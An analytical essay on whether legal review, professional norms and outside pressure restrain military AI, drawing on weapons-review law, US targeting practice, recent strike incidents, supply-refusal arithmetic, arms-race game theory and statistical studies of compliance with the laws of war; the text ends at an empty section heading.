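# Do legal review and professional norms restrain military AI only in institutions that already have them?

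## The question and the terms it uses

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through surveillance, propose targets and plan operations. Some of these institutions employ lawyers who vet weapons and strikes, investigators who look into mistakes, and officers trained to object to unlawful orders. Others have weak versions of these checks, or none. Governments that discuss the control of military AI rely heavily on such checks. A sceptic can answer that these checks restrain only the institutions that already have them, and that a less careful army or company may do what a careful one declines to do.

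Suppose an analyst believes an armed group stores rockets in a house, and someone proposes bombing it. In a US strike cell, the operations-room team that handles strikes at short notice, an intelligence officer has to show that the house is a military objective. A specialist called a weaponeer chooses the munition and the aim point, and the staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and nearby buildings. A military lawyer asks how recent the intelligence is and what connects the house to the group. If the likely harm is high, the decision may go to a more senior commander. Huntley (2022) described these steps in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, drawing on his service as a Navy lawyer (a "JAG", or judge advocate general) between 2006 and 2016. A militia commander with the same drone and the same video would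 have no estimate and no lawyer, so any hesitation would have to come from him.

American practice is less orderly than the sequence suggests. The lawyer advises but cannot veto a strike. Strikes in self-defence often go ahead without a formal damage estimate, and these estimates are poor at predicting harm to passers-by.

### Checks from inside and pressure from outside

Internal accountability means the checks an institution applies to itself. External enforcement means pressure from outside the institution, by courts, parliaments, other states, suppliers or the press. Internal checks take several forms, which differ in when they act and how much force they have.

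A weapons review happens before a weapon enters service. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (text reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC). Some of the states drafting the treaty wanted an international body to make this judgement, but the idea won little support, and the job went to each state separately (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute, 2025). States need not publish their reviews, and no international body oversees them, according to Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision. Only a few countries had formal procedures when the ICRC wrote its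 *Review of new weapons*.

Goussac and Liivoja list several reasons why AI makes legal review harder: reviewers may be unable to predict how a machine-learning system will behave, developers keep changing the software after the review, and companies often hold the performance data. A state that reads "weapon" narrowly may also decide that software needs no review if it harms nobody directly. Lawyers still dispute basic points about the review, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must carry it out, what it must cover, and whether the duty also binds states outside the treaty.

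Targeting legal advice concerns a particular strike or target, while a weapons review concerns the weapon in general. Article 82 of the same treaty requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed more than 60 military lawyers, commanders and others in the US and Israeli forces, traces the practice in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. In Vietnam, US officers chose air targets in locked rooms that lawyers could not enter. By the Gulf War of 1990–91, lawyers were systematically vetting planned targets. Commanders now sometimes treat advice as permission and ask their lawyer "can we go ahead?" They can also ignore it. Jones describes a commander in Afghanistan who struck a convoy carrying civilians after his lawyer had warned him that nobody had positively identified it and that children were present. About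 85 per cent of US targets in the campaign against Islamic State from 2014 were "dynamic", which leaves minutes or hours for legal advice that a planned strike would get over weeks.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when troops may use force and who must approve it. They can be stricter than the law, as with the US standard of "near certainty" that a drone strike would harm no civilians. Because they are orders, a government can loosen them without changing any treaty.

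Investigation and discipline come after the event and depend on someone being allowed to examine it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Defence officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required for such work, could not investigate major incidents like this one. A separate Pentagon inquiry went ahead, but five months after the strike the Pentagon had published nothing. The public reconstruction came from the Associated Press and the monitoring group Airwars (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

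Professional norms are the standards that officers and military lawyers hold each other to, whether or not a rule compels them. An essay on Just Security, a law and policy site, recalls General John Hyten, then in charge of the US nuclear arsenal, saying that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would tell him it was illegal and offer lawful options. An actual case arose in early 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the heads of the US military's commands about cutting a programme to protect civilians. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One, reports that none of them endorsed abolishing it. The norm led them to object, but Hegseth still gutted the programme.

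External enforcement works through people who don't answer to the commander. In a letter by Crow and Warren (2026), members of Congress demanded explanations for the cuts. A company can set supplier conditions, which are limits on use written into a contract, a licence or the product itself. Secrecy weakens most of these outside pressures. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, compares a chatbot that invents legal citations, which a judge soon notices, with a faulty targeting tool whose performance data are classified and whose victims cannot sue. Some bodies are both internal and external, such as an inspector general, who works inside a department but also reports to the legislature.

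### Constraint comes in degrees

"More constrained" and "less constrained" actors differ in how much internal accountability they have, and an actor can move along that scale within a year or two, as the United States did. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm. Its inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth had still not announced a decision on them in April 2026, but officials had already stopped the steering committee's meetings, ended funding for the data system and lost or reassigned many of the staff. According to Defense One, the workforce fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Generals then backed a proposal to restore it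 to 70 people. In Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026), a former Pentagon adviser describes more than two decades of similar progress and setbacks.

A check can also stop working while it still formally exists. After a US strike killed 11 people on a Venezuelan boat on 2 September 2025, Maurer (2025), in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, judged that military lawyers would probably have advised against it. According to later reporting relayed by Fox News, a lawyer was in the room when the admiral in charge authorised a second strike that killed two survivors, but the lawyer's advice was not known. The number of lawyers is therefore a poor measure of constraint, and any classification of countries by whether they have checks needs to state the date it applies to.

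### Three claims that can come apart

The sceptic's argument bundles together claims that need different evidence.

The effectiveness claim is that internal checks reduce harm in the institutions that have them. It gains support if civilian deaths fall after a force tightens its rules and rise after it loosens them, while the enemy, the terrain and the amount of fighting stay much the same. It loses support if nothing changes, or if the forces that adopt strict rules were already harming fewer civilians. In that case, a selection effect makes the rules look effective because the forces that adopt them already meant to comply. A single disaster such as Minab decides little. It can be cited as proof that the checks fail, since US forces still had lawyers and lists of protected sites, or as proof that they matter, since the strike came after the cuts.

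The boundary claim is that internal checks do not bind actors who lack them. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, because a lawyer at a US headquarters has no say over another country's artillery. The open question is whether restraint reaches such actors indirectly, for example through allies who train them, imitation, or a seller's conditions. If armies without legal services use a new tool just as freely whatever their neighbours do, the claim holds. If they begin to set up reviews after working with more constrained partners, it is too strong. If a foreign court or a supplier stops them, internal checks still have not bound them, but the pessimism that usually accompanies the claim is misplaced.

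The displacement claim is that restraint by one user or supplier moves the activity to another with fewer checks. In use restraint, a user limits what it does with a tool, and displacement would mean that a partner force or contractor carries out the strike instead. In supply restraint, a supplier refuses to sell or share the tool, and displacement would mean that the buyer goes to another seller. Evidence supports the claim if refused buyers soon obtain an equivalent elsewhere. It counts against the claim if they go without, wait years or settle for something worse, or if they would have chosen the other seller anyway, since the refusal did not move them.

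The word "displacement" tends to blur the difference between a refusal that prevents only some harm and one that increases it. Suppose a buyer would cause harm H with the tool it asked for. After a refusal, it finds a substitute with probability p and causes harm S with that. The refusal then prevents H − pS on average. If H and S are both 10 and p is one half, it prevents 5. If the buyer is certain to find an equally harmful substitute, it prevents nothing. Refusal increases harm only when pS exceeds H, which requires a substitute more harmful than the original, perhaps because the second seller monitors nothing. For example, if S rises to 25 while H and p stay the same, refusal adds 2.5. This calculation omits slower effects, such as the income that a less careful seller gains.

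Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon barred the company, and according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, other firms, including OpenAI, were recruited to take over its role. Whether this counts as displacement depends on whether those firms accepted the work Anthropic had refused or only the rest of it.

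### Drones, spyware, exploits and AI

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries missiles or bombs, usually flown by a pilot at a distant ground station. Commercial spyware is phone-hacking software that private firms sell to governments; Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known example. Once on a phone, it can copy messages and switch on the microphone. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a device or network. Spyware needs exploits to get onto a phone, but intelligence agencies also find and stockpile them for their own operations.

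An AI decision-support system helps people in a chain of command to analyse data and make decisions. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that it may propose targets or calculate the civilian harm to expect from an attack. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without a further human decision. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, compares the two and examines the case for regulating them together. The US military's main example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intercepted signals and social media posts, and commanders can use it to generate targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage afterwards. In The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines and war*, a European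 general said that such tools were taking armed forces from ten targets a day to 300.

Companies deliver AI models in two ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, monitor use or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer.

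How much a decision-support system restrains its user depends heavily on the user. One targeting tool searches the area around a proposed target for protected sites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the customer decides how wide to search, against which lists and how many times. An Israeli source told The Economist that AI can help a good intelligence officer avoid civilian deaths, but will also produce targets for one who cares less about who gets hurt. Checks can also fail when users are careful. The school hit in Minab, Iran, had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a legal analysis on Just Security. People familiar with the strike first blamed humans, not AI, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.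 In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found old intelligence, stale imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. The accounts conflict on the software's part in the error, but under either one, a person may have been able to check the target.

Drones, spyware and exploits serve as precedents because their histories are longer and better documented than that of military AI, and because each resembles it in some way. Armed drones, like targeting software after them, raised the questions of who may strike and who may buy the technology. Spyware firms sell to governments and can attach conditions, much as the provider of a hosted model can. Exploits are the closest parallel to open weights because they are code, and a stolen copy works for the thief.

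Comparing open-weight models with drones and exploits has two serious limits. A drone has to be built, shipped and supplied with spare parts, so a government can keep it from a buyer by blocking its export. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and the developer cannot recall them after release. A slow spread of drones is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models will spread slowly, though running a large model still takes expensive chips and skilled staff. Exploits are as easy to copy as weights, but they lose their value as users patch the flaws, while a downloaded model goes on working.

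The other limit is that drones, spyware and exploits have a recognisable purpose, whereas the same AI model can draft supply orders and rank targets. That makes AI harder to count in trade statistics and easier to keep out of a weapons review. AI also changes what to measure, because decision-support software alters how many strikes a staff can propose. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as narrowing a large pool of candidates in stages. Software that widens the pool sends more cases to the same lawyers. Sullivan reports that AI tools took the Israeli military from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law weighs civilian harm strike by strike and sets no limit on the total. A force could therefore have a lawyer approve every strike, harm fewer civilians in each one than before, and still kill more people over the whole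 war.

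## Theories of whether restraint spreads, stays put or moves the risk elsewhere

Any comparison of armies with and without lawyers is subject to a selection effect, because the armies that hire lawyers may be the ones that already wanted to spare civilians. Political scientists faced the same problem when they studied whether treaties change what governments do, and their dispute shows how hard it is to solve.

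### Screening and constraining

By the early 1990s a group of scholars had found that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, and rarely need the threat of punishment to do so. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it proved little, because states choose their treaties and most treaties require only modest changes from what the members would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because its orchestras make about as many mistakes in concerts as those in a neighbouring district, but they may just have switched to easier music.

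On this view, the most important feature of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a state has to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues describe two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each could gain more for a while by cheating, and as the cuts get deeper, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of two rounds of high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent high tariffs can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. Deep promises need strong punishment, so a good record of compliance without punishment suggests that the promises were shallow.

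Military rules also vary in how much they change what an army would otherwise do. If an army bans a weapon it never wanted, its perfect compliance is not evidence that lawyers restrained it. If reviewers have approved every weapon submitted to them, the designers may have been careful or the reviewers may have been lenient.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether a treaty changes what governments do or mainly attracts those already inclined to comply. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments undertake not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with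 restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and from then on they behaved like countries that had already signed. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, so researchers cannot separate its effect from the condition of those who chose it. After a statistical correction for traits that cannot be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, she concluded that the commitment under Article VIII had little effect of its own.

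Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise harms a government, those that don't intend to comply will stay out, so a binding treaty ought to attract governments that are willing to comply. A government may also change its behaviour early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the change. Von Stein had anticipated this point, noting that countries restricted payments more often in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were guarding their reputations.

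The two sides also disagreed over the size of the effect. For a country in the second year after its last restriction, Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made new restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein estimated 13. When Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, they got 16, so selection explained only a small part of the gap. Most of it came from other modeling choices, especially how each model handled time. They also found a technical flaw that made her estimates unreliable. Their own method, which compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, gave an effect close to the original 27.

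The exchange supports a real effect but leaves its size in dispute, and military law differs from the IMF case in two ways. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions, so it did much of the screening itself. No similar body decides which armies may appoint lawyers, so selection may be weaker. But legal review may also constrain armies less, because investors can punish a government that breaks its word on payments, while an army that ignores its lawyers often does so in secret. Following one force from the years before a change of rules to the years after it is a better test of whether military checks work than ranking forces against each other. Even then, commanders may tighten their rules just when the fighting eases, which would make the effect of the rules hard to isolate.

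### How a rule might reach outsiders

The claim that rules restrain only institutions that already have them would be too strong if rules also influenced armies that never adopted them, which can happen through reciprocity between enemies. In draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University, the political scientist James Morrow treats the laws of war as rules that enemies enforce on each other. No authority stands above armies at war, so a limit lasts only if each side does better by keeping it while the other does, and each expects the other to keep it. A treaty helps by putting that expectation in writing. An army without lawyers may therefore treat prisoners decently to get its own captured soldiers back alive.

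Reciprocity fails when one side openly rejects the rule, or when it still gains from breaking the rule after the enemy retaliates. Reciprocity can also make things worse. In June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings in the Japanese city of Fukuoka. Japan had passed a law in 1942 that made air raids on its territory punishable by death, and a colonel later testified that its purpose was to deter more raids. On 15 August his group of officers beheaded seventeen captured airmen, even though they had just heard the emperor announce the surrender and there were no more raids to deter.

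Constructivist scholars put more weight on socialisation. In their view, a government that sees itself as law-abiding, and wants others to see it that way, adopts the standards that go with that role. Officers who train beside a more constrained army might come to regard legal advice as part of being professional. Morrow objects that scholars often infer a norm from how states behave and then use the norm to explain that behaviour. The theory has stronger support where an army followed a norm to its own disadvantage.

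Stigma works through a weapon's reputation. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, contrasts expanding bullets with poison gas. The Hague conference of 1899 banned the bullets because of the wounds they caused, but many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations. This is a crude form of the boundary claim, and the colonial powers set the boundary themselves. A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons, and a 1993 convention banned their production and possession and gave an international body the power to inspect. Trabucco attributes the stronger taboo against chemical weapons to near-universal condemnation combined with monitoring. States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon to condemn, and algorithms leave few physical traces for inspectors to find. She adds that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central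 to military power.

Dependence on a supplier or ally can spread restraint without changing anyone's views. A buyer that relies on a more constrained state for spare parts, software updates or intelligence has reason to accept its conditions. The supplier has less leverage if it also needs the buyer. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that the American chipmakers Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than at home, so Washington's export controls threatened its own industry. Allies can push each other towards more restraint or less. Finland has decided to bring back anti-personnel mines, while its close partner Sweden reads the treaty that bans them strictly. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), expects this difference to make joint operations harder and the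 allies to look for ways to reconcile military needs with the law. That would not mean that Sweden's restraint had spread to Finland.

### When refusing to sell lowers harm

In the formula for a refusal, H − pS, S covers all the harm a buyer does with a substitute. For a group of refused buyers, it helps to split that harm up. A share f of them find a substitute, use it q times as often as they would have used the original, and cause k times as much harm with each use. The group then causes f × q × k times the harm it would have caused without the refusal, so refusal lowers total harm only if that product is below 1.

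To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose 80 per cent of the buyers find a substitute (f = 0.8) and use it 90 per cent as much (q = 0.9). If the substitute is as harmful per use (k = 1), f × q × k is 0.72 and the refusal cuts harm by 28 per cent. If it is 50 per cent more harmful per use (k = 1.5), f × q × k is 1.08 and harm rises by 8 per cent. Harm stays the same when k is about 1.39.

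A buyer going elsewhere doesn't prove that a refusal backfired. Critics also have to show that the substitute was much worse, or that there were more victims for some other reason.

The simple version treats all buyers as alike, which they seldom are. The most ruthless government may also be the most determined to find another seller. If the 20 per cent of buyers who go without would have caused only 5 per cent of the harm, f should be 0.95 instead of 0.8. With q = 0.9 and k = 1, the product is then 0.855, and the refusal cuts harm by 14.5 per cent, about half as much as before. Delay makes the refusal more effective. Over a five-year period, buyers who wait two years for a substitute use it for only three-fifths of the time. In the original example, q then falls from 0.9 to 0.54, the product falls to 0.43, and the refusal removes more than half the harm.

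A refusal can also help a new seller get started, and that seller may go on to supply countries the first one never dealt with. China's entry into the armed drone market is a familiar example of this worry. Any harm those extra customers do must be added to the product. In the example with 0.72, extra harm equal to 30 per cent of the original would bring the total to 1.02, so the refusal would do slightly more harm than a sale.

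A supplier can also show restraint by selling with conditions. Suppose conditions would cut harm to 60 per cent of what an unconditional sale would cause. On the original figures, a refusal leaves 72 per cent, so the conditional sale does less harm. Refusal does less harm if the buyer ignores the conditions and the supplier can't detect it or won't cut the buyer off. The arithmetic also leaves out responsibility. A firm may decline to take part in killing or spying even if it expects someone else to do the work.

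### Limiting one's own strikes, and the race argument

Restraint in use works differently because there is no customer to lose to another supplier. When an army calls off an air strike on a house, the harm doesn't happen unless a partner force carries out the strike instead. The restraint would raise harm overall only if something else followed, such as a defeat that gave a crueller enemy control of more people.

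Suppose a strict rule spares 100 civilians but makes the army more likely to lose a town where the enemy would kill 2,000. The rule leads to more deaths than it prevents only if it raises the risk of losing the town by more than five percentage points. Anyone who argues for looser rules on these grounds is assuming that the increase in risk exceeds a threshold like this, and commanders in the middle of a battle have reason to overestimate that increase.

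An army with rules may also loosen them because its rivals have none. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument when he ordered the US military to build AI into a range of its systems. According to Lawfare, he said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, drew a milder conclusion. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, but that the speed of Russia and China also made responsible use more urgent.

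At a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, later counted 40 signatories, against more than 60 at the previous summit in 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed. A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* named two obstacles that both countries face. One is how fast AI changes. The other is that military secrecy makes any rules very hard to verify and enforce, so each side worries that the other will benefit from its restraint without returning it.

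Whether that fear makes it rational to drop safeguards depends on which game the rivals are playing. The table gives one country's payoffs in two standard games, again with invented numbers.

| Game | Own choice | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep checks | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Drop checks | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Keep checks | 4 | 0 |
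| Stag hunt | Drop checks | 2 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by dropping the checks whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both kept them. In a stag hunt, each side does better by keeping them as long as its rival is more likely than not to do the same. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the wider AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that US-China competition is closer to a stag hunt, because both countries gain by avoiding mistakes such as a spiral of escalation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

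These models mostly concern the race to build advanced AI, and the answer may differ for a targeting tool. It depends on what an army gains by dropping a particular check unilaterally. If a legal review takes a week and the software is reliable, skipping the review may save a week. But an army that skips testing may end up with a system that fails in battle, whether or not its rival also skips testing. An army gives up little military advantage by keeping some checks, because they prevent strikes that wouldn't help it, such as bombing a school.

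Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that countries that believed they were in one might cut corners on testing. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy of removing safeguards to get ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that national security requires stronger rules. Neither argument proves that a country will never lose by being more careful, but both put the burden on those who want to remove a safeguard to show how much speed they would gain and what that speed would achieve.

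Anti-personnel mines offer a test of these theories outside AI. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans them, and 164 countries had ratified it by early 2025, though not the United States, China or India, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia has not joined either. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, March 2025) recommended leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Those four countries and Finland have now left, Poland last, in February 2026, and Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada and the UN say the treaty does not allow (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Finland plans to restart mine production (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026).

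The race argument therefore correctly describes what some governments do, but it explains the timing less well. Russia was outside the treaty when these countries joined and for the decade or more that they kept to it. The FOI study of Finland gives most weight to new judgements about Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine, along with political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's own population and economy. Norway also borders Russia and is not among the five. The restraint gave way when governments came to think they might need the weapon; having a rival outside the treaty had not been enough to end it. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the promise had become deeper although its text had not changed. Military AI may face that pressure sooner, because many armed forces already regard it as essential.

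### Restraint without accountability

Armies that answer to no court or parliament still have reasons to limit their use of AI. Their rulers want to control their own forces, especially where the army is the most likely source of a coup. A system that opens fire by itself could start a war the ruler didn't choose, a worry some Chinese military writers share. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US government. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work, so for now the agreement is more evidence of a shared interest than of changed conduct.

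The wish for control can also make AI attractive. Morrow recalls that Richard Nixon, facing removal from office in 1974, could in theory have ordered the 82nd Airborne Division to arrest Congress, and that its commander would almost certainly have refused. Software would not refuse such an order unless someone built it to. A ruler who distrusts his officers may therefore prefer a machine that carries out every order, if he is confident that it will obey only him.

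Commanders also avoid tools they can't rely on. A targeting system that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones endangers any army, whether or not it has legal review, and a general whose career depends on an operation will want to know how often the system fails. This reason is weaker when the errors harm other people. A commander whom nobody will hold responsible for harm to civilians may be satisfied with a system that identifies enemy tanks well and civilians badly.

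Fear of retaliation is strongest between states that can badly hurt each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, although they trusted each other very little. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may be easier to reach over nuclear weapons than in other areas, even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. People who cannot retaliate get no such protection. For example, the colonial powers read the ban on expanding bullets as protecting European soldiers, whose governments could retaliate in kind, but not the peoples those powers were conquering.

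An army restrained only by self-interest would be most cautious where AI could harm the army itself. It would keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions and test the systems that might hit its own troops. It would have much less reason to limit AI that picks out insurgents in a weak neighbouring country or watches its own country's citizens.

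## Statistics on which states obey the laws of war

If unaccountable armies show restraint only when the enemy can retaliate, that pattern should appear in past wars. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) codes how well states complied in the twentieth century's wars between states. It scores each state's conduct towards each opponent, so American conduct towards Japan in the Second World War is separate from Japanese conduct towards the United States. Each record covers one of nine subjects, including prisoners of war, aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, war at sea and the treatment of civilians. Morrow and Jo rated five aspects of each record, one of which was the quality of the evidence, and built a single measure of compliance.

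### Ratification and retaliation

Morrow analysed these codings in a 2007 article and in a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), which covers wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. In the article, Morrow found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty once they had ratified it, but that ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. This is close to the sceptic's position, since it suggests that ratifying a treaty restrains only governments that already have courts, parliaments or a press to hold them to it.

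Apart from the form of government, *Order within Anarchy* finds that states restrained themselves more when both sides had ratified the treaty, and that when one of them broke the rules, the other was more likely to do the same, according to Adam Chilton's review, *Gaming the Laws of War*. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers act on what they expect of their enemy. He describes an American medic on the river Roer who put on his Red Cross bib, stood in view of the Germans and fetched a wounded man in a wheelbarrow, while soldiers on the two banks shouted to each other to hold their fire. One German kept shooting, but the medic got the man back. In the Pacific, the medic Robert Thobaben carried a carbine and never painted a red cross on his helmet, because he expected Japanese soldiers to aim at it.

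Ratifying a treaty may also reveal a government's intentions without changing them. Morrow argues that ratification screens out states that don't mean to fight within limits, which is the selection effect again. Chilton concludes that if campaigners push reluctant governments into ratifying, an enemy can infer less about a government's intentions from its ratification.

Germany treated prisoners so differently on its western and eastern fronts in the Second World War that one average score would misrepresent both. According to figures Chilton takes from the book, about 100,000 Western prisoners (4 per cent) died in German camps, against more than 3 million Soviet prisoners (57 per cent). Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war and the Soviet Union had not, and Chilton interprets the contrast as an effect of reciprocity. But Nazi leaders planned the war in the east as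 a war of racial conquest, so ratification can explain at most part of the gap.

Compliance also varies by issue. Morrow found it was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. He attributes the difference to commanders' control, since they can lock up gas shells but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Much of the democracies' poor conduct was in aerial bombing, on which the law was unclear before and during the Second World War.

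AI targeting software shares features with both gas and bombing. A headquarters buys and configures it, which should make its misuse easier to prevent than misuse of a rifle. But the law on it is unsettled, as the law on bombing was. An enemy can also rarely tell whether software proposed a target, so it has trouble retaliating in kind for a breach, and an enemy far behind in AI would have no similar system to use.

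In the closing chapter of his book, Morrow (2014) writes that only the threat of retaliation can restrain autocracies, that they often don't fear it, and that they may even welcome it. They might welcome it because a ruler who wants his soldiers to fight to the end benefits when the enemy mistreats prisoners, since fewer of his men will surrender. Morrow adds that restraint by one side alone can weaken the threat of retaliation. This is a problem for internal accountability, because a military lawyer who forbids reprisals may remove part of what restrains an autocratic enemy.

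### Deliberate killing of civilians

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than others, even among democracies that had joined or in wars where both sides had. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition and counterinsurgency, in long wars, and when they had expansive war aims. The study split the two world wars into several fronts, which gave those wars extra weight, but repeating the analysis without them gave consistent results.

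This conflicts with Morrow's findings less than it seems to, because Valentino and colleagues studied the treatment of civilians, where Morrow found the worst compliance. That is also the most relevant area for military AI, since most of the worry about AI targeting concerns civilians.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), a study of wars from 1816 to 2003, the political scientist Alexander Downes argues that governments attack civilians either out of desperation, to limit their own losses and force the enemy to give up, or to clear the population from land they want to annex. His example of desperation is Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a critical press at the time. Downes later found, in *Restraint or Propellant?*, that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than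 50,000 civilians in a war. In wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more.

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure. Valentino and colleagues count deaths, while Downes's 2006 study records only whether a state made civilians its targets. Downes also leaves out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. Valentino and colleagues, who consider such judgements hard to make objectively, keep them in.

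All three studies concern deliberate killing. They cannot show whether the legal advice that commanders now get on air strikes works, because that advice is mostly about deaths commanders foresee but do not intend.

### Pressure from allies and trading partners

Governments with weak checks of their own may still worry about how their partners will react. Prorok and Appel (2014), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, tested this on the wars of 1900 to 2003. They reasoned that an outside state will put pressure on a government at war if it has both the will and the means. A democracy that values human rights has the will, and an alliance, trade or shared membership of international organisations gives it the means. They found that governments that had ratified the treaties protecting civilians were more likely to comply when they had relatively strong democratic partners of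 this kind. Their follow-up, *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, found that a state killed fewer civilians when countries that had ratified those treaties carried more weight among its allies and trading partners.

These results are the best statistical evidence against the pessimism that goes with the boundary claim, because they suggest that external enforcement can restrain governments that would not restrain themselves. However, the data cover ties that make pressure likely, not threats that anyone actually made. States with many democratic trading partners may also differ from others in ways that make them less likely to attack civilians regardless of pressure. And the pressure lasts only as long as the partners care about such attacks.

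Rebel groups are an extreme case, since they cannot ratify treaties and few have lawyers. According to a Lieber Institute article on measuring compliance, some researchers have found that rebels who want legitimacy follow the laws of war to win international support.

### Treaties against torture and political killing

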